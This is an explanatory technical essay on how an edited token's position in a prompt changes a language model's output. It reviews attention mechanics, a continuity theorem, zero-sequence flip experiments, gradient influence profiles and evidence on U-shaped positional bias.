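# How the position of an edited token in a prompt changes a language model's output

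## What happens when one token of a prompt is changed

A language model continues text by splitting its input, the prompt, into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and computing the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Changing one token in the prompt can change these probabilities a great deal or hardly at all. An *edit* is the replacement, insertion or deletion of one or a few tokens, and the *output shift* is how much the model's probabilities or answer change as a result. The size of the shift depends partly on the edit's position in the prompt. This matters mostly for testing, because people check a model's robustness by editing prompts, and the same model will look less robust if all the edits fall in a sensitive region than if they fall elsewhere.

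Results can differ greatly within one paper. In *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models to continue a row of 190 zeros, then changed one randomly chosen zero to a one. In 100 attempts per model, no model changed its next token. They also replaced one token in Python functions (for example, an equals sign with the word "for") so that the code no longer compiled, and asked the models whether the code compiled. This edit changes the correct answer, and Llama 3 8B Instruct did change its answer, but in only 21% of the pairs.

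### From the prompt to a prediction

Most current language models are *decoder-only transformers*. Such a model first looks up a vector, called an *embedding*, for each token, so a prompt of $n$ tokens becomes $n$ vectors, one per position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every vector.

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. From the vector at position $i$ the model computes a *query*, and from the vector at each position $j$ a *key* and a *value*. The product of query and key gives a score $Z_{ij}$. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, write the next step as

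$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(Z_{ij})}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(Z_{ik})}.$$

This function, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The update for position $i$ is then the average of the value vectors, with $A_{ij}$ as the weight of position $j$. (Real models run many such computations side by side in each layer and call them heads.)

The sum in the denominator stops at $i$ because the *causal mask* lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. For example, the third token of a prompt receives no information from the fourth.

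The layer does not throw the old vector away. It adds the attention update to it,

$$X^{(t)} = X^{(t-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}(X^{(t-1)}),$$

where $X^{(t)}$ holds the vectors after layer $t$. The connection that carries a position's own vector forward unchanged, ready for this addition, is the *residual path*. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately, without moving anything between positions.

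Apart from the mask, nothing described so far depends on the tokens' positions. *Positional encoding* adds this information, and two schemes for doing so are ALiBi and RoPE. ALiBi subtracts a penalty $m(i-j)$ from the score, where $m$ is a fixed slope. Since the weights are exponentials of the scores, this multiplies the weight of a token 50 places back by $e^{-50m}$ before the softmax normalizes the weights. RoPE instead rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position. The rotations partly cancel when the score is computed, leaving only a dependence on the difference $i-j$. Both schemes therefore encode the distance between two tokens rather than their absolute positions in the prompt.

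After the last layer, the model has $n$ finished vectors, but the next-token prediction usually depends only on the last token's vector (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, *Transformers need glasses!*, 2024). The model maps this vector to one number per vocabulary item, and another softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. Everything the prompt contributes to the next token has to pass through this one vector of fixed size. The resulting loss of information is called over-squashing. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes that it most affects the last token, which is the only one that generates the next token.

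To write more than one token, the model picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. Each appended token moves the last position one token further from the edited token in the prompt.

### Which vectors an edit can reach

Replacing the token at position $i$ changes only one vector before the first layer, the embedding at $i$. After the first layer, every vector from $i$ onward can differ, because each of those positions can attend to position $i$. The vectors before $i$ stay the same. Pasten and colleagues state formally that a layer's output at position $j$ depends only on inputs 1 to $j$.

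Early edits therefore affect more of the computation. In the smallest Llama 3.1 model, which has 32 layers, an edit at position 10 of a 200-token prompt can alter 191 vectors per layer, or 6,112 in all. An edit at position 195 can alter 6 per layer, or 192 in all. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) gives the intuition that an earlier position has more tokens after it that attend back to it, and so has more chances to influence them.

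Earlier tokens also have more routes to the last position. In a two-layer model with a five-token prompt, information from the first token can be at any of the five positions after layer one and end at the last position after layer two, so it has five routes. The fourth token has two routes and the fifth has one. The gap widens quickly with more layers. In a three-layer model, the first, fourth and fifth tokens have fifteen, three and one routes, respectively.

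But a count of routes is not a measure of influence, because each route carries a weight. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, derive an upper bound on how strongly one position's final vector can respond to a small change in another position's embedding. The bound is a constant times a sum over all routes, and each route contributes the product of the attention weights along it, with an extra share for every step that stays in place on the residual path. A thousand routes of negligible weight can add up to less than a single strong one. (The bound also treats the attention weights as fixed, whereas a real edit changes them as well.)

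Late edits have an advantage in how much weight they carry at the last position. The last token needs no attention to reach that position, since the residual path carries its vector there directly. A token a few places earlier does need attention, but ALiBi hardly penalises it at that distance. An early token can also reach the last position in a single attention step, because attention does not have to pass through the positions in between, but it competes for weight with every nearer token. The architecture alone does not determine whether an early edit's wider reach matters more than a late edit's shorter route. How the mask, residual path and encoding combine over many layers is a separate and harder question.

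Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues also studied how an edit spreads through a model. They gave Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, a paragraph about Shakespeare, replaced "greatest" with "best" in its second sentence, and compared the vectors in every layer with those of the original. The change spread much further when they removed the special token that normally opens the text. That token acts as an *attention sink*, meaning that it receives a large share of the attention whatever the text is about. Because its value vector is small, attending to it adds very little to the other tokens' vectors. The experiment tracked only internal vectors, however, and a changed vector in the middle of the prompt need not change the prediction.

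### Kinds of edit and ways of counting position

Replacing one token with another leaves every other token in its place. Inserting a token shifts all later tokens one position to the right, and deleting one shifts them one position to the left. Under ALiBi or RoPE, two tokens on the same side of an inserted token keep their distance from each other, but two tokens on opposite sides become one position further apart. An insertion therefore changes both the content of the prompt and the distances between some of its tokens. An experimenter can change the content alone only by replacing tokens.

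A one-letter typing error can split a familiar word into several unfamiliar tokens, for example by replacing one token and inserting two more. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compared typing errors with formatting slips (an extra space, a wrong capital) and paraphrases. They found that typing errors changed the model's internal vectors most, and attributed this to the disrupted tokenisation. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues chose "best" as the replacement for "greatest" partly because the swap keeps the number of tokens constant.

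The measured effect also depends on how the experimenter picks the edit. A *random edit* is chosen without regard to its effect on the output, like the flipped zero in Pasten and colleagues' experiment. A *searched edit* is one that an optimiser selects because it changes the output most. Averages over random edits measure ordinary sensitivity, while searched edits measure something close to the worst case. Ordinary and near-worst-case sensitivity may peak at different positions in the prompt.

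The position of an edited token is commonly measured from the start of the prompt ($i$), from the end ($n-i$, which is 0 for the last token) or as a fraction of the length ($i/n$). In a 200-token prompt, an edit at position 180 is 20 tokens from the end, at a fraction of 0.9. In a 2,000-token prompt, an edit at a fraction of 0.9 is 200 tokens from the end, and one 20 tokens from the end is at a fraction of 0.99. If all prompts in an experiment have the same length, each measure determines the other two, so one cannot tell from the results which of them the effect depends on. Pasten and colleagues used one fixed length for their row of zeros. Liu and Chu measured position more coarsely, comparing the first half of a prompt template with the second half.

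### Where the prompt really ends

Chat models use a *chat template*, which surrounds the user's text with fixed tokens that mark who is speaking and ends with a marker that opens the model's reply. The prompt therefore usually ends with this marker rather than the user's last token, so an edited token's distance from the end has to be measured from the marker.

For example, Pasten and colleagues print in full the prompts from their code test for Gemma 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3. Each prompt opens with a general instruction and two example exercises with their answers, and the edited function is in the third and last exercise. A question of about twenty words follows the function, then markers that close the user's turn and open the model's turn, and then the word "Answer" with a colon. Even an edit in the last line of the code is therefore a few dozen tokens from the end, and the model makes its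 prediction at the same colon in both versions of the prompt.

The last position is also special in theory. Pasten and colleagues prove a continuity theorem for decoder-only transformers whose positional encoding stays within fixed bounds. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$ there is a share $\delta$, independent of prompt length, such that two prompts of equal length that end in the same token and differ in at most a share $\delta$ of their positions have output distributions within $\varepsilon$ of each other. In a long enough prompt, replacing any single token except the last can therefore change the output only slightly. The theorem does not cover changes to the last token. The required length depends on the model, and the 21% of changed answers in the code test suggest that ordinary prompts can be much shorter than that.

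Barbero, Banino and colleagues show a narrower result for insertions. Repeating the last token of a sequence changes the final vector by an amount that shrinks toward zero as the sequence lengthens, so an insertion at the very end can have almost no effect. Their proof assumes that positional information fades to zero with distance, but Pasten and colleagues say no standard application meets this assumption.

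### How to measure the shift

$P$ is the next-token distribution on the original prompt, and $Q$ is the distribution on the edited one. Researchers commonly use four measures to compare them.

The *log-probability difference* for a chosen token $y$ is $\log Q(y) - \log P(y)$. Liu and Chu use the correct answer as $y$ and list as a limitation that the measure covers only that token.

*Total variation* takes in the whole distribution. It is half the sum of the absolute differences,

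$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|,$$

and gives the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. It runs from 0 to 1.

*KL divergence* weighs the change in log-probability by the original probabilities,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. It has no upper limit and is not symmetric: swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally gives a different number.

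The *flip rate* is the share of edited prompts whose top next token, or final answer, differs from the original's. Pasten and colleagues report a flip rate, though they don't call it that, as the number of changed next tokens out of 100.

To illustrate how the measures behave, suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, and two edits to the same prompt, one early and one late, give the following results.

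| | Original | Early edit | Late edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B, C | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.66, 0.23, 0.11 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 |
| Log-probability difference for A | – | −0.06 | −0.56 |
| Total variation | – | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| KL divergence (nats) | – | about 0.004 | about 0.21 |
| Top token | A | A | B |

For the early edit, the absolute differences are 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01, so the total variation, which is half their sum, is 0.04. The KL divergence is $0.70\ln(0.70/0.66) + 0.20\ln(0.20/0.23) + 0.10\ln(0.10/0.11)$, or $0.0412 - 0.0280 - 0.0095 \approx 0.004$. For the late edit, the differences are 0.30, 0.30 and 0, so the total variation is 0.30, and the KL divergence is $0.70\ln(0.70/0.40) + 0.20\ln(0.20/0.50) \approx 0.21$. Only the late edit changes which token is most likely.

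The late edit had the larger effect by every measure, 7.5 times as large by total variation and more than 50 times as large by KL divergence. The flip rate records only that the late edit changed the answer and the early one did not. It also depends heavily on how close the top two probabilities were before the edit. If the original distribution had been (0.46, 0.44, 0.10), moving 0.02 from A to B would have flipped the answer with a total variation of 0.02, half that of the early edit in the table. A low flip rate may therefore mean either that edits have little effect or that the model was already confident.

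### Three views

The invented numbers make the late edit the stronger one, but whether real models behave this way is in dispute.

One view is that edits near the end of a prompt change the output most, and Pasten and colleagues found this with the row of zeros in the models they tested. Another is that edits at either end matter more than edits in the middle. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) average the influence of each position over many texts and often find a U-shaped curve. A third view is that the most sensitive position varies from prompt to prompt. Sensitivity may also depend on model size. In two model families, Liu and Chu found that the smaller models' internal vectors were more sensitive to edits in the second half of the template, while the larger models' were more sensitive to edits in the first half.

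## The view that edits near the end shift the output most

The best direct evidence for this view comes from a second version of the row-of-zeros experiment. In the version described above, Pasten and colleagues flipped one zero at a random position, and no model changed its next token. In the second, they flipped many more zeros and controlled which part of the row they flipped them in.

### The zero-sequence experiment

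The row of 190 zeros again followed a short instruction to complete the sequence with zeros and ones. The researchers changed a share of the zeros to ones, from 1% (a single flip) up to 50% (94 flips), but always left the last symbol as a zero. For each setting, they generated 100 altered rows and counted how many made the model predict something other than a zero. They repeated this with 12 models, including three sizes of GPT-2, three Llama models and Phi-4.

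To place the flips, they drew positions from a Beta-Binomial distribution, which has two shape parameters, $u$ and $v$. The average position is $189u/(u+v)$, so the flips cluster near the end when $u$ is much larger than $v$ and near the start when $v$ is much larger than $u$. Pasten and colleagues used eight settings:

| $u$, $v$ | Average position | Where the flips gather |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 5 | 17 | close to the start |
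| 2, 5 | 54 | first half |
| 0.999, 0.999 | 94.5 | almost evenly spread |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 94.5 | both ends |
| 2, 2 | 94.5 | broadly around the middle |
| 5, 5 | 94.5 | tightly around the middle |
| 5, 2 | 135 | second half |
| 5, 0.5 | 172 | close to the end |

The last of these is quite extreme, with about two thirds of its draws falling in the final tenth of the row.

Across models, flips near the end changed the next token much more often than flips in the middle, and flips near the start hardly ever changed it. Pasten and colleagues show the counts as curves, not in a table, so the size of the gap for any one model is hard to determine. The version they later published at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, has the same abstract as the preprint.

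The number of flips also mattered. When the flips were spread evenly, the models' output barely changed until flips made up about a fifth of the row. With nine flips, all but two of the models kept the same next token in all 100 attempts.

### Why most edits should fade in a long prompt

The continuity theorem described earlier comes from the same paper. Under that theorem, no token's output probability differs much between two equally long prompts if the prompts have the same last token and differ in at most a small fraction $\delta$ of their positions.

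The theorem assumes that the positional encoding is bounded, that the model has a fixed number of layers, and that all its functions are continuous, so a tiny change in a vector never causes a jump. RoPE meets the first condition, but ALiBi does not seem to, because its penalty grows without limit as tokens get further apart. Under ALiBi, the nearest tokens can keep a roughly fixed share of the attention as the prompt grows, so the effect of editing one of them need not fade.

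The argument is easiest to follow for a single layer. Before normalisation, every attention weight lies between a smallest value $c$ and a largest value $C$, which depend on the model but not on the length of the prompt. If $k$ of the $n$ tokens change, together they hold at most a share

$$\frac{C}{c}\cdot\frac{k}{n}$$

of the last position's attention. The attention update is a weighted average, so it cannot move far when this share is small. For example, suppose the largest weight is 100 times the smallest. An edited token with the largest weight, among 189 tokens with the smallest, holds 100/289 or about 35% of the attention. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens it holds about 0.1%.

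The causal mask complicates the argument when there are several layers. The second position can attend to only two tokens, so editing the first token may change the second position's vector a great deal, and the next few vectors as well. Pasten and colleagues handle this by setting aside a small stretch at the start of the prompt, say the first 1%. Every later position attends to at least $n/100$ tokens, so the edited tokens make up at most $100\delta$ of those tokens. If $\delta$ is one in a million, that is one in 10,000. Nearly all the vectors after the first 1% therefore stay close to their originals, and the same argument applies to the next layer. The differences can grow with each layer, but since the number of layers is fixed, a small enough $\delta$ keeps the final difference below any chosen limit.

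None of this applies to the last token, so the theorem exempts it. The model computes its output directly from that token's vector, and the token's query determines how much attention every other token receives. Researchers reported in 2024 that an insertion after the final token of the chat template affected whether models refused requests, while the same insertion earlier in the prompt did not.

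The theorem gives only limited support to the view that late edits matter most. It has a special case for the last token, but its guarantee for the second-to-last token is the same as for a token in the middle. So the theorem does not predict the gradual rise in sensitivity towards the end of the row of zeros, which is an empirical finding about prompts of moderate length.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens to a late edit as the prompt grows. A model reads a row of bits followed by a stop symbol, then has to reproduce the row. The paper compares a row of 0s with the same row ending in a 1, so the edit comes directly before the stop symbol. As the rows got longer, the gap between the two output distributions shrank, both in a small transformer trained only on copying and in Gemma 3 4B. The probability of copying the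 final 1 correctly fell sharply. The Gemma results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes tried to end the line or its turn too early. An edit very near the end can therefore lose its effect if enough identical tokens come before it.

Pasten and colleagues also tried to undo the dilution. In eight models, they replaced the softmax with a variant that multiplies the attention scores by the logarithm of the prompt length (about 5 for 190 tokens). This variant keeps attention concentrated as prompts grow, and the theorem does not cover it. The models became much more sensitive to flips. This fits the explanation, but the models had been trained with the ordinary softmax, so the replacement may simply have disrupted them.

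When explaining why the proof is difficult, the authors say that causal masking gives earlier tokens more influence, yet in their measurements early flips hardly affected the predictions. These could both be true if the remark is about vectors inside the model. Changing the first token strongly affects the next few vectors, because those positions have little else to attend to, but these vectors are only a small part of what the last position attends to. The authors do not discuss this apparent conflict, and their experiment does not show whether early edits matter more in other kinds of prompt.

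### Older experiments with damaged context

The idea that recent words matter most is older than current language models. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) studied an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the text so far. They shuffled, replaced or dropped earlier words and measured the increase in *perplexity*, which is higher when the model gives the actual next words lower probabilities. The model used about 200 tokens of context on average. Word order strongly affected its predictions within the most recent sentence but not more than 50 tokens back, where the model seemed to retain little more than the topic.

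This is not very surprising for an LSTM, since information about an earlier word has to survive every later update of the summary. A transformer can attend to an earlier word directly, so the result might not have carried over.

*Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun et al., 2021) largely supports this view. It tested two transformers designed for long inputs and found that shuffling or randomly replacing tokens more than 2,000 places before the predicted text had very little effect on perplexity overall. However, these changes did make words harder to predict if their last appearance was in the distant text, presumably because the models had been copying them. When a word also appeared nearby, removing its distant copies made no difference.

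The effect of a distant edit depends on which token it changes. In *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, O'Connor and Andreas (2021) tested which information in distant text helps transformers predict English. Most of the useful information was in content words and local word order. Removing other kinds of information had little effect on accuracy, but keeping only the named entities, or only the identity of the document, reduced it significantly. This suggests that changing a distant noun is more likely to affect the output than changing a distant "the".

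These experiments support the view that later tokens matter more on average, but they don't directly test single edits. They damage large parts of the context at once and average the result over many predicted words. If one distant token is crucial for one prediction in a thousand, it will barely affect the average.

### Newer measurements on natural text

*Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer than earlier work to measuring output shift against distance from the end. It tests how much of the end of a text a model needs to make the same prediction it makes from the whole text. The researchers took passages from news, stories, government reports and other documents, and kept the cases where the model predicted the actual next token correctly and confidently. They then hid everything except the last 32 tokens and gradually revealed more, until the model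 again gave the correct token a lead of at least 0.2 over the next most likely token. With Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2 7B, the last 96 tokens were enough in 75–80% of cases in texts of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens.

This is strong evidence that most next-token predictions don't need distant text. But a model whose prediction stays the same when an early sentence is hidden may still change that prediction if someone replaces the sentence with a contradictory one. Selecting confident predictions also favours cases that are hard to overturn.

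The result is weaker when the whole distribution must match, rather than only the top token. Under the looser criterion for a match, short contexts are still enough for most predictions. Under the stricter one, many predictions need either very little context or almost all of it, mainly in the shorter texts. So distant text often shifts the probabilities without changing the most likely token, which a flip rate would not measure.

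*How Token Influence Decays with Distance* (2026) gives a curve for single tokens. The method is to calculate how strongly the next-token prediction responds to a very small change in each earlier token's embedding. In Pythia models and Qwen2.5 0.5B (both small, open models) on books and Wikipedia text, the typical response at distance $r$ from the end was close to

$$a + b\,(r+1)^{-p},$$

with $p$ usually between 0.8 and 0.9. To see what this means, take $p = 0.85$ and ignore the constant $a$. A token 10 places from the end then has about 13% of the last token's influence, a token 100 places back has 2%, and a token 1,000 places back has 0.3%.

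This is probably the clearest support for recency on ordinary text, because it measures the effect of one token at a time on the prediction itself. It also shows that influence fades slowly. On the same assumptions, each distant token matters little, but the 900 tokens at distances from 100 to 999 together have about three quarters of the influence of the nearest 100. The main weakness is that the response to a tiny change in an embedding may be a poor guide to the effect of replacing a word, which is a large jump from one embedding to another.

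*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) also reports a slow decay with distance, close to a power law, and finds that the decay is slower in larger models. If this holds for the largest current models, late positions may have less of an advantage there than in the small models whose internals researchers can easily examine.

In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) studied real changes of wording. One test replaced a single word in a Wikipedia sentence, added the same human-written passage after the original and edited sentences, and compared the model's internal vectors at points along the passage. Other tests used paraphrases, translations and unrelated sentences. In trained models, beyond the first layers, the difference between the vectors shrank roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$ after $t$ tokens of shared text, with $\alpha$ between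 about 0.55 and 0.7. At ten times the distance, between a fifth and a little over a quarter of the difference therefore remains.

These differences are in internal vectors, not in predictions, although Xiang cites a 2026 study by Marklová and colleagues that found a similar fading in the output distribution. The changed sentence is always at the start, so adding text after it increases both its distance from the end and the total length. The design therefore can't show whether the difference shrinks because the edit is farther from the end or because it is a smaller part of the text. Xiang favours the second explanation, dilution, which is also the mechanism behind the continuity theorem.

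The two studies report different results for untrained models. In Xiang's experiments, the effect of the changed text also faded roughly as a power law in networks with random weights, but more slowly than in trained ones. In *How Token Influence Decays with Distance*, randomly initialised models did not show the power law. Both results may be correct, since one study compares internal vectors and the other measures how the prediction changes. It therefore remains unclear how much of the recency effect comes from training.

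### Where the case is weakest

The row of zeros shows the largest contrast between late and early edits, but there are several reasons not to generalise from it to ordinary prompts.

First, the late flips changed what a sensible continuation would be. With 94 flips crowded towards the end, the row starts with zeros and ends mostly in ones. A person asked to continue it might well answer "one" too. The models may have followed the most recent pattern because it was the best guide to the next symbol. If so, the experiment gives little evidence about the effect of an edit near the end of, for example, a legal question.

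Another problem is that the evidence that late flips matter more comes from rows with many flips, while a robustness test usually changes one token or a few. In the version with single flips at random positions, about five of the 100 should have landed within the last ten available positions, and none of those changed the prediction either. The effect of many flips together need not equal the sum of their separate effects, because several ones in a row can establish a new pattern where a single one looks like noise.

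The outcome is also very coarse. After a long row of zeros, a model is presumably very confident that another zero comes next, so a late single flip might have had ten times the effect of an early one and the count would still have been zero for both.

The next token is also not always a good guide to the rest of the answer. In their code test, Pasten and colleagues also tried two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, which generate a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. These changed their answers in 79 and 74 of the pairs, compared with 21% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. They differ from Llama in many other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. But it is plausible that when a model writes out intermediate steps, the edited token has more chances to affect the answer, wherever it is in the prompt.

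Ordinary text also seems less stable than the row of zeros in tests of longer outputs. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced random tokens in Wikipedia passages and compared what the models generated from the original and edited versions. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, GPT-2's outputs differed by 0.18 with 5% of the tokens replaced and by 0.58 with 30% replaced. Flipping a similar 5% of the row of zeros left the next token unchanged in nearly every model. However, Chan and colleagues chose the positions at random, so their averages can't be used to tell whether late replacements changed the output more.

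However, the researchers may have understated how much the end matters, because their zero-sequence design never changed the last symbol, which is the one position the theorem doesn't cover.

The experiment did not include edits to the beginning of the prompt. The instruction to continue the sequence came before the row of zeros, so even the earliest flips came after it. The results show that sensitivity rises along the row, but not whether the opening tokens are as sensitive as the last ones. Influence over the whole prompt could still be U-shaped, high at both ends and lower in the middle.

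## The view that both ends outweigh the middle

The strongest evidence for a U-shaped curve comes from measuring how much a model's prediction responds to each position in the prompt and averaging over many texts. Herasimchyk and colleagues did this for ten open models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. Five (Falcon, two sizes of MPT and two of BLOOM) use ALiBi, and the other five (three sizes of Qwen2.5, Qwen3 8B and SmolLM3 3B) use RoPE, though SmolLM3 omits it in some layers.

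Each model processed 1,000 passages of web text, cut to 256 tokens. The passages had no closing question or chat template, so the last token was whichever one fell at the cut.

### The gradient score

For each passage, the researchers took the token $y$ that the model considered most likely to come next. They then calculated how fast its probability changes when the embedding $e_j$ of the token at position $j$ moves slightly:

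$$g_j = \left\| \nabla_{e_j} P(y) \right\|_2 .$$

The gradient $\nabla_{e_j} P(y)$ is a list of slopes, one for each number in the embedding, and the double bars stand for its length, which is the slope in the steepest direction. If $g_j$ is 0.02, moving the embedding a distance of 0.1 in that direction changes the probability by about 0.002.

The researchers averaged the scores at each position over all passages, then divided by the total so that the 256 values add up to one. The resulting influence profile shows how influence is divided among the positions, but not whether one model is more sensitive overall than another.

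Because the averaging comes first, passages with steep slopes count for more. The softmax contributes a factor of $P(y)(1-P(y))$ to every slope. This factor is 0.25 when the top token has a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 when it has a probability of 0.99. The profile therefore mostly describes passages where the model's prediction was uncertain, which are also where an edit most easily changes the answer.

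Falcon 7B and Qwen3 8B, the paper's two main examples, both had U-shaped profiles. The paper describes the profiles of the ten models as a group as broad and "often U-shaped", so some models may not fit the pattern.

### How high the ends stand

Herasimchyk and colleagues publish their profiles as curves and give no numbers for the height of the peaks or for the last token's share of the late peak. But another of their results gives a rough idea of the balance between the two ends. They compared each measured profile with a theoretical one that puts nearly all the influence on the first token. They measured the difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the prompt's length.

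If one profile has all its influence on the first token, this distance equals the average position of the influence in the other profile, where 0 is the start of the prompt and 1 is the end. The distances for the ten models ranged from 0.58 to 0.66. A flat profile or a symmetrical U would give 0.5, so the late half has more influence than the early half, but not overwhelmingly so.

A pure recency curve with the power-law decay described earlier (an exponent of 0.85 and no constant) would give an average position of about 0.79 in a 256-token prompt. The measured profiles therefore have more influence far from the end than that curve does. An average position can't show whether this influence peaks early or is spread through the middle, so the evidence for an early peak is still the shape of the curves.

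Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, measured how a token's influence varies with its position in Qwen2 0.5B, using 200 sequences of 2,048 tokens from a question-answering dataset. In the trained model, a token at the most influential position had about 1,000 times as much influence as one at the least influential position. In the same model with random weights, the ratio was about 100.

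In Chowdhury's untrained network, the late peak covers only the last token. Training spreads it over the final 10–15% of the sequence, or roughly 200 to 300 tokens. If larger models behave the same way, edits well before the end can also have some of the late effect. However, he tested a single small model and measured changes in the final vector inside it, not in its predicted probabilities.

Influence also varied within the middle of the prompt. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators, the trained model's profile had spikes where one excerpt met the next, and he reports smaller U-shapes between them. A token in the middle of a prompt can therefore have a lot of influence if it opens a new passage.

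### Longer prompts

Herasimchyk and colleagues repeated their measurements on Wikipedia passages of 2,048 tokens. The profiles still had peaks at both ends, although the height of each peak varied between models.

The end of a prompt may have more influence as prompts get longer. In all five RoPE models, the distance from the first-token profile rose with passage length, from 0.62–0.65 on 256-token Wikipedia passages to 0.67–0.76 on longer ones. This interpretation assumes that the theoretical profile stays concentrated near the first token in longer passages. That is doubtful under ALiBi, because the distance penalty limits how far back each layer reaches, and three of the five ALiBi models had smaller distances on the longer passages.

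### Blanking out a token

A gradient only describes the effect of a tiny change, so Herasimchyk and colleagues also tried a large one. They set the embedding to zero at one position at a time, measured how much this changed the originally predicted token's score before the final softmax, and averaged the results as before.

The two methods agreed quite well. On the 256-token web passages, the Wasserstein distance between the blank-out and gradient profiles ranged from 0.03 to 0.10 and averaged 0.06, so turning one profile into the other would require moving the influence about 15 positions on average. Blanking out also avoids the problem of near-certain predictions, because the score before the softmax can still change a lot when the probability is close to 1.

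This is the best reason to think that the U-shape isn't an artefact of gradients. Such artefacts are a real possibility. *Explanation Bias is a Product* starts from the observation that methods for assigning importance to input tokens can explain the same input very differently, because each method has its own biases, including preferences for certain positions.

The check is less informative about the exact shape of the peaks. Suppose one profile puts 30% of the influence on the last token, and another spreads that 30% evenly over the last ten tokens. The distance between these profiles is only about 0.005, although their practical implications for a tester are very different. Herasimchyk and colleagues acknowledge that a small distance doesn't guarantee the same shape at each point.

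Blanking out a token also differs from an ordinary edit, because an embedding of zero corresponds to no word and is unlikely to have appeared in training. And a single token's score can change without any shift in the output, because the probabilities stay the same if every token's score rises by the same amount.

### What a gradient can tell about replacing a word

Replacing a word is a much larger step than the gradient covers, and the slope may change a lot along the way.

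For example, suppose the model is choosing between two answers and gives the first a probability of 0.99. An edit then lowers the first answer's score by 5 relative to the second. The slope of the probability with respect to the score is about 0.01 at the starting point, so the gradient predicts a fall of 0.05. The probability actually falls by 0.59, to 0.40, and the model now favors the second answer. If the starting probability is 0.5, the gradient instead overestimates the change. It predicts a fall of 1.25, which is impossible, while the actual fall is 0.49.

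Errors like these would cancel out of the profile if they were the same size at every position, so an error that depends on position is more serious. A small change to an early name barely affects how strongly the last position attends to it, but replacing the name with a comma might remove that attention entirely. If early tokens matter mainly through a few strong attention links like this one, the gradient could understate the effect of replacing them compared with replacing late tokens.

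The direction of the change also matters. The gradient score uses the steepest direction, but the only available replacements are a limited set of other embeddings, and there may be none in that direction. The score is therefore more like a searched edit than a random one, although it only covers tiny steps.

I trust the gradient profile as a rough guide to where the model is responsive, and the blank-out check makes it more credible. But the profile doesn't predict the flip rate for real replacements at each position.

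### "Lost in the Middle" and what came after

The best-known evidence for a U-shape comes from an older study, *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which tested how well models find information in long prompts rather than how an edited token changes their output. It used two tasks, which *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) summarises. In one, a model answered a question from a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and the researchers varied that document's position. In the other, the model looked up the value for a given key in a long list. Accuracy was highest when the relevant item was near the start or the end and lowest when it was in the middle, and no model did equally well at all positions.

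*Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) tested recall from lists of 20 facts in Pythia, a family of small open models. After the developers updated the models that year, all of them still showed primacy (better recall of facts near the start than in the middle), but only some showed recency (the same advantage for facts near the end).

*HELMET* (2024) placed the relevant item at six evenly spaced depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best when the item was near the end. In the long inputs, they often did better with items in the middle than with items at the start, contrary to a U-shape.

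*Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to reconcile these results. It measures input length as a share of the context window, the longest input a model can take. Accuracy dipped in the middle when the input filled up to about half the window. Beyond that, primacy weakened and recency grew, until accuracy mostly rose towards the end of the input. For a model with a window of 128,000 tokens, the change would come at around 64,000. Most robustness tests use prompts far shorter than that, so if the pattern carries over to edits, both ends should matter more than the middle in those tests.

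Training can also reduce the dip. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) reports that Mistral 7B lost much less information in the middle after further training on questions whose answers depended on short segments placed throughout contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. A current model may therefore not have a weakness found in 2023, because its developers may have trained against it.

Some recent evidence suggests that primacy persists. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) tested Gemma 4 for order effects under ten conditions and found that the direction of the bias was consistent but its size varied. The bias was 0.17 nats in one condition, where 10 of 13 test items showed primacy, and 0.88 nats in another, where all 13 did. These results come from one model family and may not hold for the largest commercial models.

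Some reports of primacy may have little to do with position. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) lists work by Guo and Vosoughi among several studies with findings comparable to those of an earlier experiment, in which a model chose the labels presented first more often than later ones. But it also notes that small numbers are more common in text than large ones, so a model that prefers label 2 to a higher-numbered label may be responding to the number rather than its place in the list.

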